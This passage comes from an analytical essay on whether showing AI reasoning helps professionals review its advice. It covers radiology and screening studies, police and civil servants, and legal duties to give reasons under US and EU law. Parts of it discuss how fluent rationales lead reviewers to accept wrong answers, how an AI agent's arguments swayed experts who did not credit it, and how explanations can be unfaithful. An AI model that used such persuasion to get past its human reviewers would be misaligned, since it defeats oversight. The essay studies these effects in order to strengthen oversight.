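| Followed right diagnoses, incorrectly explained | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed wrong diagnoses, incorrectly explained | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

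### Better review or better advice?

Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with the reasoning and 30.6% without it, which suggests that the reasoning didn't help them catch mistakes. Their ability to distinguish right diagnoses with correct explanations from wrong ones without correct explanations was also similar in both groups (d′ of about 1.8). The model made only four mistakes when it reasoned, so the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement, but these figures don't support the paper's explanation.

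Part of the 7.2-point gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it did not. When the model was right, about nine in ten radiologists were too, so one more correct case could raise a group's accuracy by up to 4.5 points. The actual effect is probably smaller, because some radiologists solve a case despite wrong advice. The rest of the gain may come from chance or from radiologists accepting more of the model's correct diagnoses, especially when the explanation was flawed. Each group had fewer than 25 people, and the margin of error for the gain runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

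Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of better advice in two ways, with different results. A regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct still favored showing the reasoning (P = 0.016). They also looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three groups or wrong in all three, and in those cases the reasoning had no significant effect. The second check is weak because, judging by the paper's percentages, it seems to have included only eight cases. Accuracy with the model's help was around 90% or higher in those cases, so nearly all the advice must have been right, and the check could hardly have shown whether reasoning exposes mistakes.

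Spitzer and colleagues also report that the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists. Radiologists who saw its reasoning would therefore have done better by copying its diagnosis each time. Bansal and colleagues found the same problem in the early studies of explanations.

The 12-point gain is still useful, because a hospital benefits from more correct diagnoses whether the model or the radiologist improved. But the model's better advice is a reason to let it reason before it answers, which a hospital could do without showing anyone the reasoning.

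The list of five diagnoses led to the most overreliance. Radiologists followed 80% of its wrong first choices, and d′ was only about 0.3. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. That is plausible, but the model was wrong about different cases in each group, and radiologists may have made some of the list's seven mistakes without it. In the study by Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against a single answer produced less overreliance than any other text, so offering alternatives probably doesn't cause overreliance by itself.

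### Adding reasoning to the same advice

A cleaner test keeps the advice fixed and adds only the reasoning. Yu, Chen and colleagues did this in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) with 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital, from recent trainees to consultants in blood diseases. Each doctor diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases three times: first alone, then with ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and finally with the model's reasoning and analysis as well.

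The list significantly improved the doctors' scores, but adding the reasoning did not significantly improve them further. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, doctors mostly failed to improve or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not correct this. Doctors saw the reasoning last, after they had already answered twice, and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. The study also had so few doctors and cases that it could have missed a modest benefit.

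Another medical study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), reports a more favorable result. Its 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with an AI's explanations than with its predictions alone, and the gain had no clear relation to their experience. This AI was built to give explanations like a dermatologist's, so the study is evidence that suitable explanations can help experts, but not that a language model's reasoning would.

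### Good arguments for wrong diagnoses

A better-written explanation helps if the diagnosis is right, and Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital studied what happens when it is wrong. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that ten readers interpreted chest images from 100 patients. RT Medical, a company blog, adds that the readers first chose a diagnosis from several options without help, then saw the suggestion and rationale of one of two models. One model was right on 76% of cases and the other on 27%.

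The researchers scored the quality of each rationale out of five. When rationales scored higher, readers rejected fewer right suggestions (an odds ratio of 0.79) and accepted more wrong ones (1.71). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the number they are multiplied by. For a reader who accepts 80% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, applying each ratio once raises these shares to about 84% and 53%, and d′ falls from about 1.1 to 0.9. On these figures, better rationales make readers more likely to accept suggestions overall and worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

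One patient was a 50-year-old woman with a mass in her chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and described a well-defined nodule that took up contrast dye strongly and unevenly. The rationale scored four out of five, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis, but the correct one was a solitary fibrous tumor. In another case, the same kind of fluent description helped. Three of five readers had missed a fungal infection, and all five diagnosed it correctly after they saw the model's answer.

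However, the researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random. A model's rationale for a wrong diagnosis is probably most convincing when the scan resembles that disease, and readers would be more likely to make the same mistake on those scans even without the rationale. Every reader who saw the model's suggestion also saw a rationale, so the study cannot show whether they would have done better with the suggestion alone.

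### How much does expertise protect?

Expertise was the strongest safeguard against accepting wrong suggestions in the Song study. Its odds ratio was 0.54, which would lower a 40% acceptance rate to about 26%. Readers' confidence in their own diagnosis helped less, with an odds ratio of 0.80.

An August 2026 study of skin disease in *Nature Medicine* compared experts and non-experts more directly, giving 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people different kinds of AI help, including a diagnosis alone or with a language model's explanation. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), wrong AI diagnoses reduced lay people's accuracy by 14.6% without an explanation and by 21.1% with one. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations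 more convincing. Perhaps a vague explanation gives readers less to disagree with.

The physicians were much harder to mislead. MIT IMES says that wrong advice did not mislead them, while Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, says that the persuasive effect was much weaker with clinical training but did not disappear. Adding an explanation to the diagnosis did not make the physicians more accurate. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone and by 17.7% with an explanation, but DHInsights describes the difference as not statistically significant. The explanations did help them judge when to be confident in their own answers, which could matter if an unsure doctor then asks a colleague or orders another test.

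Experts also seem to gain less from AI advice in general. In the study by Yu and colleagues, less experienced doctors improved significantly, but specialists in blood diseases did not. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports the same pattern for brain scans. In an older study of chest X-rays, described in Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, annotations on the image significantly improved how internal medicine and emergency doctors performed, but not radiologists. Annotations show doctors where to look, so they are closer to the kind of explanation that lets a reader verify an answer.

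Spitzer and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well. Among radiologists judging cases in their own specialty, those who saw the reasoning were 13 points more accurate than those working alone, and those who saw only the diagnosis were 8 points more accurate. Part of that difference is again due to the better advice.

Experts can still improve the model's advice by giving it better information. In the brain-scan study, the model was more accurate when a more experienced reader described the scan to it. Song's more accurate model, GPT-5, also worked from radiologists' descriptions, while the older GPT-4o received only the images and patient details. AuntMinnie credits the descriptions with raising accuracy from 27% to 76%, but the newer model must account for some of the gain.

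### Screening applications for a prize

Many professional reviewers, unlike radiologists, make judgments that can't be checked against a known correct answer. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux et al., 2025) studied 228 people who screened 48 real proposals for a global health competition run by MIT Solve. Screeners decided whether each proposal met a minimum standard and should advance. They worked alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with both a recommendation and a written rationale.

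Across 3,002 decisions, rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI but did not improve the quality of their decisions compared with recommendations alone. Both groups with AI did better than unaided screeners. According to a newer version of the paper, quoted in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, because screeners followed too many recommendations to reject proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

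*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier draft by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports that on criteria that were matters of judgment, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. On factual criteria, a rationale made no significant difference. A screener can check a factual claim against the application, but has no similar way to refute a well-phrased opinion that an idea is weak.

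When the AI recommended failing a proposal on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were shown the AI's rationale. The rationale may have given attentive screeners something to test, or screeners who already disagreed may have clicked around for evidence to support their view.

The effects were similar for the 72 experts and the 156 community volunteers, which seems to conflict with the medical studies. But the researchers counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, and such people may know the competition well without knowing much about a particular health technology. Song's readers, by contrast, had expertise in the type of image they were judging.

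MIT Solve later used a related tool to screen applications. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that staff checked 80 of the tool's decisions and agreed with 70. The tool's stated reasons were less reliable. When people and the tool both rejected an application, the staff thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong 53% of the time. They judged only 63% of its longer rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants.

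A screener who overruled the AI whenever a reason was wrong would therefore have advanced many applications that deserved rejection. A court applying *Chenery* might send back a correct rejection that rested on a wrong reason, but a screener usually only has to get the decision right. Accurate reasons matter more to the rejected applicant, who may rewrite the next application around them.

### Police officers and civil servants

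Public officials resemble the agencies and judges in the legal evidence more closely, but few experiments have tested explanations on them. In *"Just Like I Thought"*, Friso Selten and colleagues (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Some recommendations matched the officers' professional intuition, and some came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust.

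Officers who accept advice only when it agrees with their first impression are not obeying the machine blindly, but they perform no better than that first impression because the system cannot correct their mistakes. When the officer and the system are wrong in the same way, their agreement makes the mistake look well supported.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert, but did not test explanations. They found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it fit a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert. The civil servants did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc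 suggest that they were more alert because of a recent national scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases.

If that is the reason, officials' behavior depends partly on what has recently gone wrong around them, and their alertness may fade. Neither study had officials read the long, fluent reasoning that models now produce. Such reasoning might sway an officer more than the explanations in the Dutch study did, especially when the officer has no strong intuition about the question.

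### When both answers are defensible

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied how far an AI's arguments settle questions on which competent experts disagree. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, and the third was in its fellows program. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyze data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy.

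The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists, who did not know about the coin flips, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would mean that the agent had no influence. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which was not statistically clear.

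Nobody in this experiment accepted a wrong answer, so the terms "overreliance" and "discrimination" don't apply. The specialists may have had no strong preference and sensibly saved time by accepting a reasonable suggestion. No group saw the agent's preference without its arguments, so the experiment can't show how much the arguments contributed. But if thousands of analysts use the same agent, they could all settle the same disputed choices the way it prefers, while each analysis looks like an independent expert's work.

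The specialists' explanations would not have revealed this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, they gave plausible reasons that left out an important influence. A supervisor who read those reasons would be reviewing the agent's arguments without knowing it.

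### Expertise, workload and independent evidence

Expertise reduces the harm that shown reasoning can do more clearly than it changes the benefit. Doctors resisted bad explanations better than lay people, but there is little good evidence that a language model's reasoning improved their decisions beyond the effect of its answer alone. The people best able to check the reasoning tend to need the advice least, and those who gain most from the advice are easier to mislead. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, similarly cites evidence that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI advice more often.

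The evidence on workload is thinner, because none of these experiments varied it. In a working-paper version of the screening study, Lane and Boussioux (2025) connect the extra compliance with the mental load of rapid screening. That would fit the cost-benefit account of overreliance, since checking takes more effort when a reader is tired or hurried. But the screeners averaged only about 13 decisions each, far fewer than many professionals make in a day. Spitzer's radiologists had no time limit and still followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses. Time helps only if the reviewer has something to check. A heavy workload like that of the Utah warrant judges could make overreliance worse than any of these studies suggest.

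How much a reviewer can check depends on whether they have evidence that the model did not use. Suppose a shadow on a scan convinces a radiologist that the odds of a tumor are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, and a model then reports a tumor too. If the model's report is based on separate evidence of equal strength, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%, but if it is based only on the same shadow, the probability should stay at 75%. A radiologist who treats the second case like the first will be too confident and may skip a biopsy that would have settled the question.

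MIT researchers published a mathematical model of this problem in November 2026. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) reports that the model identifies when an AI assistant will make a team more accurate and when it will make the team worse. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) explains that decisions can suffer when people mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion.

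Reasoning could help here if it names the evidence behind the answer. A radiologist who reads that the model based its diagnosis on the shadow knows not to count the shadow twice. But a detailed description of the same shadow might make the evidence feel stronger than it is. Other radiologists, however, had written the descriptions that Song's team gave GPT-5, so a reader who followed that model was partly relying on a second person's examination of the scan.

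## How far do the lessons from officials carry over to models?

Findings about people who read reasons carry over to AI fairly easily, because the reviewer of a model's answer is still a person. It is harder to transfer findings about people who have to give reasons, because officials have careers, memories and critics, and a model has rough equivalents at best.

### What makes officials careful, and what a model has instead

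Officials who expect a review can improve a decision before they make it. A model's answer depends on its training and the text it receives, so an upcoming review can affect the answer only through one of these. Adding to the prompt that an expert will check the work may change the answer, but the model loses nothing if the expert finds a mistake.

The people who build and buy AI systems do have something to lose. Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, predicts that if judges ask how an agency's algorithm works, agency heads will insist on explainable systems because they expect lawsuits. The prospect of review would then lead the agency to choose its software more carefully, but it would not change how the software handles any particular case.

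Writing before deciding can help models as it helped Liu's judges, but that benefit does not depend on having a reviewer.

Reputation also affects officials because they face the same people year after year. The French judge who wrote two-page opinions was partly protecting his standing with the prefecture and the appeals court. A model's mistake does not affect its standing with the next reviewer, and the developer may replace the model within months. The developer's reputation lasts longer, but if customers trust fluent explanations more, protecting that reputation could lead the developer to favor persuasive explanations over sound ones. A model's track record is at least easier to measure than an official's, since an organization can test the model on a thousand cases with known answers.

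A court can punish officials for bad reasoning by annulling their rule. When a reviewer rejects a model's answer, nothing happens to the model unless the developer later uses the rejection in training. Training that rewards or penalizes written reasoning is the closest equivalent to such a punishment, but it can change what a model writes without changing what it does.

When an official gives a reason in one case, it commits them in similar cases. A model usually handles each request afresh, so a principle stated in one answer does not bind the next. But reviewers can test a model's consistency much more directly than an official's. They can run a model on the same case many times with no memory of earlier runs, which they can't do with a judge. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant, and the stated reason is that two years of experience is too little. A tester can change the two years to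 five, keep everything else the same and run the model 20 times. If it still rejects the applicant 19 times, more experience would hardly have helped, and the stated reason was a poor guide to what the applicant should change.

Of the safeguards that apply to officials, the opposing party probably has the weakest counterpart in the review of models. Someone reviewing a model's answer normally has no equivalent of the insurers in *State Farm* and sees only one side, like a Utah judge reading an affidavit. Another model can argue the other side on request, but it doesn't represent a client, and it may miss the same things if it was trained on similar data.

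The practice of checking a decision against a fixed record carries over best. Software can save the prompt, the documents the model opened and its search results, and this record may be more complete than those of many agency decisions. A reviewer can then compare the reasoning with the documents, as Justice White compared NHTSA's explanation with its earlier findings. But the record does not contain what the model learned in training, so if the model misstates a rule it learned there, the reviewer will not find the correct rule in the record.

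### Reasoning summaries and clerks' drafts

Many judges have law clerks draft their opinions, which looks much like having one model summarize another's chain of thought. In both cases, a different person or model writes up reasoning that has already led to a result.

The judge reads the draft, can correct it, and signs it. If writing out the argument shows that it fails, the judge can still change the result. By contrast, a reasoning summary does not normally go back to the model that produced the answer, so writing it can't expose a problem in time to change that answer, and nobody signs it. An agency's order is upheld or overturned on the grounds it states, but a developer who supplies a summary makes no such commitment to the reasons in it.

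*The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) describes a hypothetical prisoner who asks a clerk why the judge denied him parole. The clerk never learned the judge's reasons, but looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone granted parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner had not, so the clerk gives this as the reason. It fits every decision that morning, but the judge may never have thought about diplomas.

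Babic and Cohen argue that popular explanation software works like this clerk. Programs such as LIME and SHAP fit a simple formula to a complex model's outputs near a particular case and present the formula as the explanation, without examining the model's inner workings. At an invented law school, an applicant with a test score of 175 would conclude from one such formula that a grade average of about 3.0 was enough for admission, when the model actually required at least 3.4. A formula fitted to another applicant could contradict the first. Babic and Cohen call these explanations "insincere-by-design", though they make clear that they do not think software has intentions.

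Their criticism applies fully to after-the-fact explanations by language models, but only partly to summaries, because the model that writes a summary has the chain of thought, like a clerk with the judge's notes. But the chain of thought may not reveal what determined the answer, and the summary may leave out doubts that the chain of thought contains, as the summary of the integral problem did.

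### Whether a justification is enough

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, thinks that people mostly need a justification for a decision, which need not be what actually caused it. In her example, a bank whose algorithm refuses a loan may give any legitimate reason that fits the data, such as a low credit score, even if the bank does not know what caused the refusal. Mathilde Cohen, who observed the French deportation hearings, similarly argued that judges need to believe sincerely that their stated reasons justify the decision, but that those reasons need not be the ones that led them to it.

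Babic and Cohen reply with an example of two navy pilots flying one behind the other. The pilot in front slows down because of thick cloud but says the gap between the planes had grown too wide. Both are good reasons to slow down, but the next time they reach thick cloud, the pilot behind won't expect the one in front to slow down, and the planes may collide. Babic and Cohen also imagine a judge who cites a lack of remorse to justify longer sentences, but only when the defendant is Black. Each opinion is acceptable on its own, and only comparing cases reveals the pattern.

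The pilots show why a refused borrower, who wants to know what to change, needs the actual cause. An appeals court that only has to decide whether a ruling can stand may manage with a justification. Babic and Cohen accept that judges often can't identify their real motives and that demanding them would be pointless. They think the law can demand more of algorithms, because developers can build simple ones that anyone can follow, such as a score that adds points for grades and test results. They admit that these may be less accurate. Language models are currently more like judges in this respect, because developers mostly can't replace them with simple algorithms. No simple points system can write a legal opinion or diagnose a rare disease from a free-text history.

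Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency & Algorithmic Governance*, are much less worried about hidden workings. They note that American courts do not examine officials' minds, and see little reason for courts to examine an algorithm's. An agency that decides individual cases by algorithm could meet its duty to give reasons by disclosing:

- what the algorithm predicts and what goal its designers set for it
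- the data it used about the person, so that the person can correct mistakes
- how often it is wrong on test cases
- the results of checks that it ran as intended

Coglianese and Lehr compare this with using a thermometer. An inspector who penalizes a business for storing food at the wrong temperature must show that the thermometer is accurate and was used properly, but doesn't have to explain how it works. They also cite Adrian Vermeule's finding that the Supreme Court upheld agencies in more than 90% of 64 cases about arbitrary action since 1982, which suggests the standard is easy to meet.

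One court has asked for more. Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's secret algorithm and could dismiss those who scored badly. Nine teachers and their union sued, and a federal judge let their due process claim go to trial because, without the formula and code, their scores would remain a "mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge." Coglianese and Lehr point out that this was a preliminary ruling and that a jury might still have sided with the district.

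The thermometer comparison works for predictions with a known outcome, such as whether a factory will fail an inspection. It works less well for the question in *State Farm*, whether NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags alone, because no set of test cases contains the right answer. Coglianese and Lehr also assume that an algorithm is built for one purpose, so people can infer the agency's policy from its goal. A general-purpose language model is trained for a wide range of tasks, and people can't infer from its training goal why an agency chose one seatbelt rule over another. The agency would need to defend that choice with the usual kinds of reasons.

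Deeks wants judges to ask for more than Coglianese and Lehr think the law requires, and to work out the details case by case. A court reviewing a general rule might ask about the algorithm's data, error rate and overall behavior, while a court reviewing one person's case might ask which facts would have to be different to change the result. She also suggests that courts could defer less to an agency that relies on a private company's black-box product, because the prediction then rests on the company's expertise instead of the agency's. That would affect any agency that uses a commercial language model.

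Deeks's proposal carries the risk that developers may supply whatever explanations judges find satisfying. If judges can't tell a formula fitted afterwards from the model's real workings, demand for explanations will produce more of the fitted formulas that Babic and Cohen object to. It is safer to ask how the result changes when the facts change, because the court can have an expert test that.

### Human oversight as false reassurance

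Many governments have responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a poor algorithm because a person will check its output, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

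Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case.

Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, stress that officials working without algorithms also make well-documented errors and have biases. An algorithm with weak oversight could therefore still be better than what it replaces. This is a reason to use a good algorithm, but it doesn't support the claim that a human overseer makes a bad one safe.

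The claim that people can't oversee algorithms also seems too strong as a general rule. Spitzer's radiologists rejected most of the model's wrong diagnoses in two of the three groups that had its help, although government reviewers often lack the radiologists' training and time. Green says that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, in *Green* (Hindi, 2025), a university notice about his comments to the Financial Times. His demand for evidence is the strongest part of the proposal, because it would make an agency find out how its own reviewers perform under their actual workload.

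### What European law demands

European law gives people affected by automated decisions a more direct right to an explanation than American law does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In both cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

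The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the same formula produced over a year, so that she could check her own.

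The Court did not adopt this list. It held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the information was a trade secret, the company would have to give it to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

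The words "actually applied" require something close to faithfulness. A plausible reason like the parole clerk's would not be enough. A full reasoning trace would probably fail too, because it is neither concise nor easy to follow, and a short summary would pass only if it matched what had happened. This standard is stricter than the one American courts usually apply, which accepts an adequate reason whether or not it was the real one. But a person can rarely tell whether an explanation is true. The woman in Austria had grounds for suspicion only because a good score was inconsistent with a refusal.

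Where these GDPR duties depend on a decision being fully automated, a company could try to avoid them by adding an employee who approves everything and arguing that a person now makes the decisions. EU data protection regulators have said that token involvement does not count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

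Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems that governments and companies use in hiring, education and access to essential services. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system, and must be aware of people's tendency to rely on it too much. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation from the organization that used the system. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, this right applies even if a human took part in the decision.

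| Provision | Decisions covered | Explanation for the person affected | Human review | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | Fully automated, with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied | Not required | May 2018 |
| GDPR Article 22 | Fully automated, with significant effects | Not stated in the article | At the person's request, where the contract or consent exception applies | May 2018 |
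| AI Act Article 14 | Those made with high-risk systems | Not required | People must be able to oversee and override the system | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| AI Act Article 86 | Those based on most listed high-risk systems, with significant effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not required | Apparently August 2, 2026 |

The later dates come from an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. It is less clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 starts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general start date is unchanged for provisions without their own dates, so the right seems to apply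 already. But a company might argue that nobody can use the right until the rules on high-risk systems start.

None of these provisions sets a standard for how many mistakes a reviewer must catch. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but this requirement is met even if the reviewer never does. The Act is strictest about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities, but both could confirm it after only a quick look.

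### Whose reasons are they if a model drafts them?

American agencies have started using models to write their own explanations. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. NHTSA, whose explanation the Supreme Court rejected in *State Farm*, is part of that department.

Legally, the reasons would be the department's. Under *Chenery*, it has never mattered who wrote an agency's grounds, since staff have always drafted rules for the officials who sign them. *Morgan* also usually prevents challengers from asking the Secretary whether he read the text.

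Whether officials hold the reasons a model writes for them depends on how they used it. An official might choose a rule for reasons she can state and have the model write them up, much as a clerk would. She might choose the rule first and then ask the model for the best argument for it, much as the Commerce Department's policy director looked for a rationale for the census question. Or she might ask the model which rule to adopt and sign the result.

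Coglianese and Lehr treat a decision as resting on an algorithm if the algorithm's output is the only justification for it, even if an official ratifies it as a formality. This test is harder to apply to a language model, because its output includes arguments that an official can adopt. The specialists in causal inference repeated the AI agent's arguments and mostly considered the recommendation their own.

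Quick drafting by models may also weaken the restraint that having to give reasons places on officials. If a model could write a passable justification for a no-bid contract in a minute, officials would no longer invite bids just to avoid writing one, and only the risk that someone would read it critically would restrain them.

On the other hand, a model could help an agency find gaps. If someone at NHTSA had asked a model for alternatives to detachable belts, the list would probably have included an airbags-only rule. The result depends on whether officials use the model to question a decision or only to defend it. Deeks also discusses software that sorts public comments, and thinks judges should ask how it works. If a model summarizes the comments and then drafts the replies, the final rule could include a reply to an objection that no official has read.

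The prompts would help a court tell these uses apart. But agencies generally keep internal drafts out of the record, and they will probably argue that prompts should be treated the same way. The prompt behind the humanities grant terminations became public only because the people affected sued.

An agency is also held to the explanations it gives. Suppose a model adds a sentence to a seatbelt rule stating that NHTSA prefers whichever technology the most people will use. Carmakers can quote that sentence in the next dispute, and NHTSA will have to justify any departure from a principle that none of its officials chose.

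## Which arrangements get reviewers to check the reasoning?

An organization that uses a commercial model has little control over how the model reasons, but it can decide what reviewers see, when they see it, and what they must do before approving an answer. Researchers have tested several of these arrangements with AI. Others are familiar from courts and workplaces but have hardly been tried on people who review a model's answers.

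### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who has already reached an answer can compare it with the model's, and a disagreement is a reason to read the reasoning closely. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this by asking 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and replace it with something similar but healthier. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some people saw the suggestions immediately. Others saw them only after choosing an answer themselves, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

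When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% if they faced one of the three obstacles. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time without an obstacle and 27% with one. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so wrong advice still greatly reduced accuracy, even with the obstacles. Across all questions, the obstacles made no significant difference to accuracy, so people presumably also rejected more good advice.

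These figures combine the three obstacles, so they are only indirect evidence that deciding first helps. The obstacles did not differ significantly from one another. On the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong. On the easier part, finding the ingredient, they and people who enjoy it less improved by similar amounts. People also rated the systems with obstacles as more complex.

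Later results are less encouraging. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, deciding alone first did not stop the AI's reasoning from crowding out what people knew. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. Delaying its advice did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any experiment.

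In the third experiment, 86 people sometimes saw the advice together with the photographs. At other times they decided first and saw the advice only if it contradicted their answer. Deciding first saves time, but nothing prompts people to look again when they make the same mistake as the AI. When the AI was wrong, people's first answer matched it 26% of the time.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but also lead people to reject more good advice. Their figures for final answers in this experiment show the opposite. When advice was shown immediately, people's answers matched about 94% of the AI's right answers and 28% of its wrong ones. When advice was shown only after a disagreement, they matched about 96% and 38%. People who saw wrong advice after answering correctly kept their answer 84% of the time, but this was outweighed by the cases where they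 had made the same mistake as the AI and so saw no advice.

Deciding first also takes a lot of effort. In the cost-benefit account of overreliance, it makes the reviewer do the whole task every time, which gives up much of the time the model was supposed to save. It hardly helps a reviewer who can't do the task, and most participants couldn't do the integral.

### Warnings, highlighting and unfinished advice

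An easier approach is to change the advice itself. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of doing this with 400 people. Each person answered two LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Good and bad advice were equally common on the LSAT questions.

One group saw ordinary advice with a short explanation. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. For a third, words the model had assigned a low probability appeared in red or pink. A fourth got partial advice, which gave reasons for an answer without stating it. For the jars, the explanation stopped just before the final calculation, which the reader had to do. Having to complete the argument was meant to help readers notice if it didn't work.

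The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the LSAT questions when it differed from their own. These shares are close to H and F, but they leave out cases where the person and the model agreed from the start.

| | Ordinary advice | Reminder to verify | Highlighting | Partial advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
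| Discrimination, d′ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Acceptance bias, c | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Highlighting and partial advice significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to use good advice less. Only the reminder significantly improved "appropriate reliance", which Bo and colleagues measure as the first row divided by the second. Surprisingly, this single sentence did better than more elaborate designs, but I would not count on it. The result was only just significant (p = 0.04), the researchers did not correct for testing several interventions, and it did not recur with the jars. They also expect people to start ignoring a reminder that never changes.

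Partial advice had the clearest drawback. In the jar task, it made people less likely to move towards bad estimates, but also less likely to move towards good ones (67% instead of 91%). Relative to the time they had spent on the question, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people with ordinary advice did. Some probably decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

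Everyone in this experiment answered alone first. When the model then gave a wrong LSAT answer that differed from their own, people with ordinary advice still switched to it more than half the time. Their confidence also rose more, on average, after a wrong decision about whether to follow the model than after a right one. A reviewer's growing confidence is therefore poor evidence that the review is working.

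### Arguments on both sides

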